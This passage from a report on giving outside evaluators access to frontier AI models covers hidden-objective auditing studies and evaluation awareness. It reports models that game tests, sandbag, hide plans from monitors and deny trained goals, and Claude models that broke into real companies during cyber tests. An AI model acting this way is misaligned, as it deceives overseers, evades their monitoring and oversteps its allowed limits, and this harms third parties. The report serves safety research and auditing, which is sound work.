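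Support for token probabilities was inconsistent across OpenAI's earlier models. In one programmer's tests, reported in the company forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned the probability of the token they had chosen. Requesting two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but caused a server error on the other two, though another programmer later got 20 from GPT-5.4. A researcher whose method depends on such a setting can't count on it continuing to work.

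OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to train models with it since 7 May 2026, and the same has applied since 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train new versions until 6 January 2027 and can use existing ones until OpenAI retires the underlying models. After that date, an outsider who wants to repeat the experiment by Betley and colleagues on a newer OpenAI model will have to make a special arrangement with the company or use one with published weights.

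### Copying a model through its answers

Hiding the scores protects a developer from exact extraction, but a rival can still copy much of a model's behaviour through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another. The student's weights will differ from the original's. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is over distilling someone else's model.

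In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude on an industrial scale. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might send, which may be why such copying is hard to spot one account at a time. These are Anthropic's own figures, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations.

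Reasoning traces are especially valuable for distillation because they contain the working as well as the answer. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1, most of them with the reasoning written out. The small models became much better at mathematics. A developer that shows its full traces to every customer therefore gives its competitors good training material.

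### How developers keep the trace hidden

OpenAI and Anthropic give customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning trace, and both have added further restrictions. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that an organisation may have to verify its identity before it can get summaries from the latest models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's newest models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary. Several of them may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

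Encryption alone did not keep the trace secret, according to Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking*, because a user could edit earlier parts of the conversation before sending the encrypted reasoning back, and get Claude to decrypt and print it. The server now checks that the earlier messages, system prompt and tools are unchanged. This check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. If something has changed, the customer gets an error or can have the old reasoning removed.

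Anthropic accepts that people edit conversations for legitimate reasons, such as shortening a long session. Safety testing is another legitimate reason. Suppose a model deletes a file it was told to keep, and a tester wants to know whether one sentence in the instructions caused this. She could replay the conversation without that sentence, but under the new check she also has to remove the model's earlier reasoning. If the model then behaves differently, she can't be sure which change caused it.

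### The reasons for hiding it, and the case for seeing it

OpenAI gave another reason to hide a model's reasoning trace when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company said it might want to monitor the trace for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Such monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train it to keep its reasoning polite or within policy, and it did not want to show customers an untrained and possibly offensive trace. It also cited competitive advantage and acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

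There is good evidence for the concern about training. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning trace. A second model that read the trace caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. When the researchers penalised the first model during training for revealing such plans in its trace, it kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down.

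If every customer could read the trace, a company would be under pressure to make it presentable and could ruin it as evidence. This concern and the one about copying are reasons not to show the trace to everyone, but they are weak reasons to withhold it from a few evaluators under contract. Developers have given some of these evaluators full traces.

Researchers want the reasoning trace because it can show why a model failed to write an attack on a mail server. If the model held back because it identified the task as a possible test, that would undermine the evaluation. A different model writes the short summary, which may omit a single remark in 3,000 words that the server looks fake. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers can't check this without the original.

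*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes, calls a model's reasoning trace a new but fragile opportunity for safety. It recommends that developers measure how informative their models' traces are and publish the results. Customers who see only summaries of the traces would struggle to check those measurements.

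### How far the trace can be trusted

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces mention what influenced their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a note claiming that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude Sonnet 3.7's traces mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. A trace that doesn't mention an influence is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

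These hints were so easy to use, though, that a model could follow one without writing anything down. METR repeated the experiment in August 2025 with hints that required several steps of calculation. The models then almost always wrote out how they had used the hint, because they couldn't do the calculation otherwise. This is reassuring about the most dangerous tasks, which tend to be long and difficult, but less so about a simple decision such as whether to deliberately underperform on a test.

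A model could also hide its intentions by controlling the wording of its reasoning trace. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested how well models follow instructions about their traces. One instruction was to reason about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its trace, compared with 61.9% in its final answer. Larger models did somewhat better, so future models may have more control over their traces.

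Anyone could have repeated the first hint experiment in 2025, because customers could read the full reasoning of R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. If a model returns only a summary of its reasoning, a researcher who finds no mention of the hint can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

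## Whether deeper access finds more: the hidden-objective auditing experiments

Developers now show outsiders less of a model's reasoning than they did in 2025. How much this matters depends on whether testers with deeper access find more. Researchers can test this by training a model to hide something, giving auditors different kinds of access, and seeing which auditors find it. They have run several such experiments since 2025, and the results are more mixed than the usual argument for white-box access suggests.

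### The argument before the experiments

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim, call it unsubstantiated, and argue the opposite.

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can use gradients can mount stronger attacks, so a model that withstands them has passed a harder test. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numerical values represent, can show that a model gives acceptable answers for bad reasons. For example, a hiring model might recommend men and women at equal rates but still rely on prejudiced reasoning that would show up with different applicants. They also want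 every audit report to state what access the auditors had, because when an audit finds no problems, readers can't judge that result without knowing which tests were possible.

This argument mainly concerns which tests each kind of access permits. Auditors who can run more tests don't necessarily reach better conclusions in the time they have.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue a goal that it did not reveal when asked, then asked four teams to identify the goal.

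The goal came from a known problem in training. Developers often score a model's answers with a second model, called a reward model. Reward models have quirks, and a model can raise its score by exploiting them instead of helping the user. Marks and colleagues wrote documents about fictional research that described 52 such quirks, one being that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to exploit most of the quirks and to deny having any such aim. The model also exploited quirks it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. This suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

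The teams had up to three days. The three teams that got the model's weights and training data all identified the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke the model into revealing its hidden objective, and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable subject. An auditor can ask the model an innocent question, see which features respond, and look up the texts that make the same features respond most strongly. If those texts are about flaws in reward models, the hidden objective may involve those flaws.

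The result fits the case for deeper access, but four teams are very few. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The teams also examined only one model. Without harmless models as decoys, the game run by Marks and colleagues could not measure how often auditors would wrongly accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such decoys in a later game.

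### Internals or training data?

The three successful teams had both model internals and training data, and the fourth had neither, so the game can't show which of the two explains their success. To find out, the organisers would have needed some teams with only the weights and others with only the data.

Access to the training data probably explains much of the auditors' success. The model had learned its goal from documents that described the quirks in plain English, so anyone who searched for the right words could find them. Sparse autoencoders are also more useful with the training data, because an auditor can trace a feature back to the documents it was learned from. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, also found that screening training data could flag planted examples where query-only audits found nothing, though they based this on only a handful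 of flagged samples.

But a goal that a model picked up by accident might not appear in any training document, in which case a text search would find nothing. Auditors would then have to rely more on the model's behaviour and internals than the three successful teams did.

### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated auditor

Human teams are expensive, and a team that has learned a model's hidden objective can't be tested on that model again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it many more models to investigate.

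The researchers started with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained versions of it, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flattered its users. Another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. A third cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

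The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each test, it could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses model internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
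| Raw text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

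Two of the three best tools, raw text completion and having the model write the user's side of the conversation, take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, where its training to keep the secret may be weaker. The third keeps the model in that role but supplies the first words of its answer, which can lead it into replies it would otherwise avoid. A second model, the helper, writes many varied prompts and collects the results. Without the helper, these tools were no better than plain chat, partly because the auditor often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the auditor never used it.

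Whether the five tools that use internals helped depended on how the target had been trained. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. They lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two groups with the stronger training. The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses roughly cancel.

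Some successes don't show up in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. With a sparse autoencoder, which pointed the auditor towards AI governance, the count rose to 8. With another internal tool, which describes activations in plain language, it rose to 14. But two of the tools that need only prompts and answers reached 15.

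Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often failed to use good evidence. In the model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the problems' format, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because it made models admit to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads.

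A more capable auditor would probably use more of this evidence, so the ranking of tools could change. Tests on these 56 models may also overstate how well the internal tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour can leave an unusually clear trace in its activations. A flaw that emerged gradually in ordinary training might be harder to detect there.

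These results do not show that a customer's access is enough. Sheshadri and colleagues call the best three tools black-box because they use only text, but some of them need more than a normal chat service provides. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) describe having the model complete a half-written user message as a "non-standard" form of access. A developer could offer these functions to auditors without exposing any weights or activations, and on this evidence they would help more than most of the internal tools.

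### Secrets and deliberate underperformance

Cywiński and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with the same general outcome. They trained one model to answer as though it knew the user was a woman, while denying that it knew the user's gender. Other models kept a secret word or followed an encoded instruction. A weaker model then tried to guess the secret using various tools. Writing the start of the model's answer, or having the model write the user's message, led to the right guess more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Tools that read the model's internals also improved the guesses, but by less.

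The internal tools had looked much better in an earlier draft. Cywiński and colleagues later realised that two of their models had seen too little ordinary conversation in training, which left traces of the secret throughout the models' activations. When the researchers added unrelated conversations to the training data, the tools' advantage shrank. Readers should therefore be cautious about impressive results from artificial models, because the way researchers plant a secret can make it easier to detect with internal tools.

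Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because the auditor has to notice an ability that the model isn't showing. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, gave a team of auditors five models, two that underperformed on certain tests and three that were harmless decoys.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. They classified one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and wrote that the "only model that should be deployed" was one that turned out to be sandbagging. Their classifiers for detecting deception in activations had correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

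They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. This time they got two of the five right, still slightly worse than chance. A later analysis suggests that they would probably have corrected two more verdicts if they had had time to finish their planned tests. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It also improved some of the harmless models, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it.

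One team and five models are too small a sample to give a reliable success rate, but fine-tuning on test questions was the most useful additional access. Examining activations helped less because the auditors could not tell good signals from bad ones. The game also supports Charnock and colleagues' point about time, since the auditors had a method that worked but too few hours to apply it.

Auditors do better when a model makes little effort to hide. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had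 no training in concealment, so this result sets a minimum standard for auditors and is only weak evidence of how well they would detect models that hide.

### Models that recognise tests

All these experiments ask whether an auditor can find a secret that researchers have planted. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, bases its case for white-box access on a different problem, evaluation awareness. This means a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and it matters most when the model changes its behaviour as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

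1. Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them.
2. Some of them behave better when they think they are in a test.
3. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.
4. The reasoning trace reveals this awareness only when the model writes it down.
5. Activations can reveal awareness that the model doesn't write down, and changing them can suppress it.
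6. Outside evaluators therefore need to read activations and to test the model with its awareness suppressed.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which the best of nine frontier models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. The score is the chance that a model, given one test and one real conversation, rates the test as more likely to be a test. Guessing would score 0.5. But the researchers asked the models to judge whether each transcript was a test, and a model that can tell when asked may not consider the question otherwise.

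Apollo supports the claim about behaviour with an experiment on OpenAI's o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning trace. When they removed passages where o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So awareness affected behaviour, though o3 still misbehaved fairly often when it suspected a test. An evaluator repeating this experiment would need to read and edit the full reasoning trace, but would not need activations.

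### How much weight a clean test loses

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is deceptive. Suppose also that a deceptive model would misbehave in 90% of the tests it mistook for real use, and that an honest model would never misbehave. If a deceptive model couldn't recognise tests, one clean result would lower the tester's estimate from 50% to 9%. If it recognised 80% of tests and behaved well in those, the same result would lower the estimate only to 45%.

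The measured rates are much lower than 80%. Apollo quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview voiced awareness of being tested 0.8% of the time and showed signs of it in its activations 6.5% of the time. With another tool for reading activations, Anthropic found signs of unvoiced awareness 16% of the time. In the example above, the tester's estimate after a clean result would be about 14% if a deceptive model recognised 6.5% of tests, and about 20% if it recognised 16%. Either rate would reduce the tester's confidence, but the test would still be worth running.

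Apollo nevertheless says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects the results of every black-box evaluation, which is a stronger claim than its figures support. The figures do show that awareness can be eight times as common in the activations as in the trace, so an evaluator who reads only the trace could miss most of it. Averages may also understate the problem if models recognise tests for deception more often than other tests.

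The problem has already affected outside testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case, recorded in an Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment. The trace showed the model saying so often that it was in a test that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable, and access to the trace was not enough to solve this.

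### Whether the tools are ready

One objection is that methods for reading a model's internals are too immature to justify the access. In AuditBench, these methods helped with some models and hurt with others, and in the sandbagging game, the auditors didn't trust them. If an outside evaluator cannot tell a real warning from a false alarm, access to activations will mainly lead to more disputes with the developer.

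The objection is strong when auditors don't know what they are looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking whether the evidence supports a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. An auditor testing for evaluation awareness already has a hypothesis. She can train a classifier, often called a probe, on activations from known tests and known real conversations, then apply it to new ones.

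*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes audits of this kind. It treats a probe that consistently beats chance as evidence that the model has information about being tested, even if the model behaves well. That is correct, but a model can have this information without acting on it. Tests also often share a format, so a probe may be detecting the layout of a multiple-choice question rather than the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

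Steering gives better evidence because it shows how changing a model's internal state affects its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that shifting the activations of small open models in a chosen direction made them worse at telling tests from real use and slightly reduced their general accuracy. In one of the models, random shifts of the same size did not have the same effects. Anthropic suppressed internal signals of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and, according to Apollo, saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Steering can have side effects, as the false confessions in AuditBench show, so evaluators would need to run the same kind of random control before attributing a change in behaviour to reduced evaluation awareness.

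The immaturity of these tools is also a poor reason to keep evaluators away from them altogether, although much of the research can go ahead on open models. A probe that works on Llama may fail on a larger model with different training, and only someone with access to the larger model can find out. That access need not include the weights, which could be stolen and used. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list sparse autoencoders and steering among the methods an evaluator could use with access to individual layers.

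Apollo's most persuasive recommendation is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. This holds even if internal tools aren't better than prompts in general. Anthropic considered its probes and steering informative enough to report their results on Mythos Preview. An outsider with only prompts and answers can't check whether the 6.5% is right, or whether the model behaved as Anthropic says when its awareness was suppressed.

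## Protecting the model while outsiders examine it

Giving outside evaluators the same access as a developer's own staff, as Apollo recommends, would give a thief more people, computers and passwords to target. Developers usually combine at least four risks into this one objection: someone could steal the weights, leak trade secrets, expose users' data, or do harm with a model whose safeguards are off. The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others, and a measure that protects against one may not reduce another.

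### Four risks and the evidence for them

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) collects examples of thefts and leaks, few of which involve evaluators. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

The closest case of weight theft is the leak of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of the model, including its weights, and the whole model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong argument against sending weights to evaluators, but a weak one against letting them work on a model that stays on the developer's servers.

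Trade secrets are easier to leak because many of them fit in a sentence. A contractor working for Anthropic left open a folder that listed which websites to use in fine-tuning its models. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. In February, METR (2026) described its precautions against this kind of leak. Its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only those working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. METR also warns staff that they can give information away by saying they don't have access to something or by betting on prediction markets.

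An evaluator with a permanent login to a developer's logs would put user data at risk, because thieves could steal the login. The best example of this weakness comes from ordinary software. In 2025 thieves stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce, and copied large volumes of data. Hurel and colleagues give no case of an evaluator exposing a developer's users.

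The fourth risk is that a thief with an evaluator's password could use a model with its safeguards turned off to plan an attack, or that the model could do damage during the test. This risk was mostly hypothetical until 2026.

### METR's stolen key and its exposed database

On 31 August METR (2026) published an account of two of its own security incidents. In one, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server behind a login page. A flaw in an AI-written program on the server silently switched the login off, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the system and asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that programs use to reach a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

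That is nearly $29,000 a day, yet METR took weeks to notice. Its normal work uses so many tokens that a surge did not look unusual, and its staff were used to seeing strange error messages when testing unreleased models. Nobody was paying for the tokens, so there was no bill to check and no spending limit.

The stolen key worked only on public models. METR keeps keys for unreleased models and models with their safeguards turned off behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to them. If the attacker had stolen one of those keys and METR had taken as long to notice, the attacker could have used a model that refused very little for three weeks.

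The barriers worked less well in May. METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, phished staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR's public website for viewing transcripts had a bug that let outsiders query unpublished data. The database should have held only results from public models, but someone had put some sensitive model data in it by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The hackers had tried the same web address but, as far as METR can tell, didn't find the bug.

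METR and its security consultants concluded that nobody had taken sensitive information in either incident. METR showed its account to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes at their request. It has since hired a head of security, moved its public websites onto separate systems and added spending alerts where it could.

These incidents partly support the developers' objection. METR already had strict logins, approved devices and a security certificate based on an outside audit, but none of these covered a researcher's private server. The damage stayed small, though, because most of METR's staff had no sensitive access.

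### Tests that reached real companies

Claude models broke into real organisations during cyber tests built by Irregular, a security company that works with several developers. Anthropic describes the first three cases it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

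Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs it extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of Python programs. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

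The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions, but they still had their ordinary safety training. Anthropic says the missing safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

The incidents at Anthropic went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Casar put the delay at about three months, but it was longer, because Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 test runs, had missed some transcripts. While gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer, to investigate in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January, involving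 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that view. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most replays.

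This is good evidence that testing models with their safeguards off can harm strangers. It is weaker evidence against giving outside evaluators access, because Anthropic regularly ran such tests before release, in an environment a contractor had built. Anthropic's own staff could have made the same mistake, and keeping outsiders away from the model would not have closed the internet connection. No one stole weights or trade secrets, and the test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems.

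On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported models going beyond the limits of their tests. One was again Irregular. Willison, in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a misconfigured environment had let models reach the public internet and that a fictional target had the same name as a real domain. The other partner was the UK AI Security Institute, which also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute found no escape from its test environment and no resulting harm.

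### The pause and the new rules

Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had allowed them again under new rules, set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following:

- The test runs in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester checks this before every evaluation. A test that needs internet access requires a separate arrangement with Anthropic.
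- Before the real runs, the tester has the model try to break out of the environment under close supervision.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another one.
- The prompt gives the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment, which may be wrong.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

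These rules are sensible, and most would have helped in July. The last one also gives outside testers a new argument for seeing the full reasoning trace, since they can't monitor reasoning they don't receive. But the trace alone is not enough. When Anthropic tested a trace-reading monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch such behaviour reliably.

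OpenAI has published less detail about its response. Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents* reports that the company is revising how high-risk tests handle scope, isolation, passwords, monitoring, stopping conditions and escalation. Neither company ended outside access. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and in October it published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring.

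### A room at the developer's office

The new rules protect the rest of the world from the model, but developers need other measures to protect their secrets from evaluators. The oldest is to require evaluators to work where the secrets are kept.

Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries take with visiting inspectors. An AI developer could similarly check an evaluator's background and give her a temporary account that expires when the visit ends. An escort would take her to a room with a company computer, and her own devices would stay off the network. The account would open only the files and tools she needs, and the system would record what she does. Before she leaves, someone would check her notes for secrets the contract doesn't let her take.

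On-site examination works well against bulk theft because a visitor can't memorise a model's weights, but she can remember how many layers it has, or that the next release is planned for March. It also suits conversations with staff and reading internal reports, which are hard to arrange through software.

On-site evaluation carries risks for the evaluator too. The developer owns the computer, so it can see which hypotheses she tests, and she has to trust that the model she is given is the one customers use. She may need approval to use her own software, and getting it takes up part of a short visit. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but say it is currently unfeasible. Some evaluators have since worked on site at developers for weeks, under agreements made in 2026.

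### Sending the experiment to the model

With a remote service, the evaluator works off-site and sends her code to the model. A stricter service might allow only a fixed list of operations, which is safer but rules out experiments that nobody anticipated.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's activations reveal that it can tell a test from real use. The model has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers for every token. The experiment could go as follows:

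1. She collects 1,000 transcripts of tests and 1,000 of real conversations from public sources, and writes code to analyse them.
2. The developer checks that the code doesn't try to copy weights or contact the internet. The two sides agree on what the service will return, in this case ten percentages.
3. The service runs the model on each transcript, in a closed environment, and saves the 8,192 activations from layer 40 at the last token.
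4. Her code trains a probe on 1,600 of the transcripts and tries it on the other 400.
5. The code repeats the training with the labels shuffled, as a control, and also tries the original probe on transcripts in a format it has not seen.
6. The developer checks that the output is ten percentages and releases it.

If the probe is right 90% of the time, drops to about 50% with shuffled labels and stays near 90% on the new format, the model's activations probably contain information about whether it is being tested. If accuracy on the new format is only 55%, the probe had mostly learned to recognise the layout. The researcher can do all this without seeing any activations. If the service had sent her every activation from every layer, at 5,000 tokens a transcript and two bytes a number, she would have received about 13 terabytes of data that a competitor might find useful.

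A malicious evaluator could still hide information in the results by writing code that encodes a secret in the digits of the percentages. An experiment that returns ten three-digit figures can leak about 100 bits, so stealing one terabyte of weights this way would take about 80 billion experiments. But two experiments would be enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key, and one would be enough for the number of layers in the model. The developer therefore has to keep passwords and keys out of the environment and accept that a determined evaluator could learn a few small facts. Outsiders have already worked out some such facts through public interfaces.

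The drawback for the evaluator is that the developer runs everything. It can read her test transcripts and later train the model on them. It could also run her code on a different model, or block an embarrassing result by claiming that it reveals a secret. Fixing the form of the output before anyone sees the results makes it harder to block them on that pretext. To guard against the other abuses, she needs some way to check what happened on the developer's computers.

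### Anthropic Insights: 250,000 conversations that nobody outside could read

In a pilot it reported in August 2026, Anthropic used much the same method to let outsiders study user data. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) first described the company's tool for finding patterns in conversations, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic let three outside teams use it: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

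Each team chose its own research questions and wrote a configuration specifying what the tool should look for. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the work began in February. The teams first tried their configurations on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and could then revise them. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions before Anthropic ran them on a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations for each team, all from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats with Claude, and METR studied sessions of Claude Code, a programming tool.

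The teams got totals and general patterns but not the conversations themselves, and Anthropic published the aggregate data from all three projects. Anthropic says the tool drops any group of conversations below a minimum size and never analyses an individual customer. That protects users, but it also prevents the tool from finding an isolated case of serious misuse or following one attacker's account. The samples left out business customers and programmers who connect to Claude through its API, so they don't cover much of the professional use that worries security researchers.

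Anyone can redo calculations based on the published totals. Checking whether the tool categorized the conversations correctly is much harder, because it requires reading them. The outside teams could not read them, and Anthropic says the tool doesn't show the raw conversations to its own employees either. A team could compare the tool's labels with its own reading only in the WildChat trial, where the original conversations are public.

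With samples this large, labelling errors matter far more than chance variation. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.5% of 250,000 conversations, and the tool finds every case but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 6,200 conversations, of which only 1,250 would be genuine, and the team would report a rate of 2.5%, five times the true figure. The WildChat trial might have revealed such an error for the Stanford and Oxford studies, but it is a poorer guide for METR's because long programming sessions look very different from chats.

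One remedy would be to have a few people outside Anthropic read a random sample under strict confidentiality, or to ask some users for permission to show their conversations. A few hundred conversations would be enough for a rough estimate of a 2% error rate. Even so, the pilot shows that a developer can let outsiders use private data to answer their own questions, at a scale no on-site reading room could match.

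### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the owner of the computer. It could solve the evaluator's problem of having to trust the developer's machines, because the hardware can prove which program it is running. An evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on a program that takes a model and a set of tests and returns only the scores. Both read the code.
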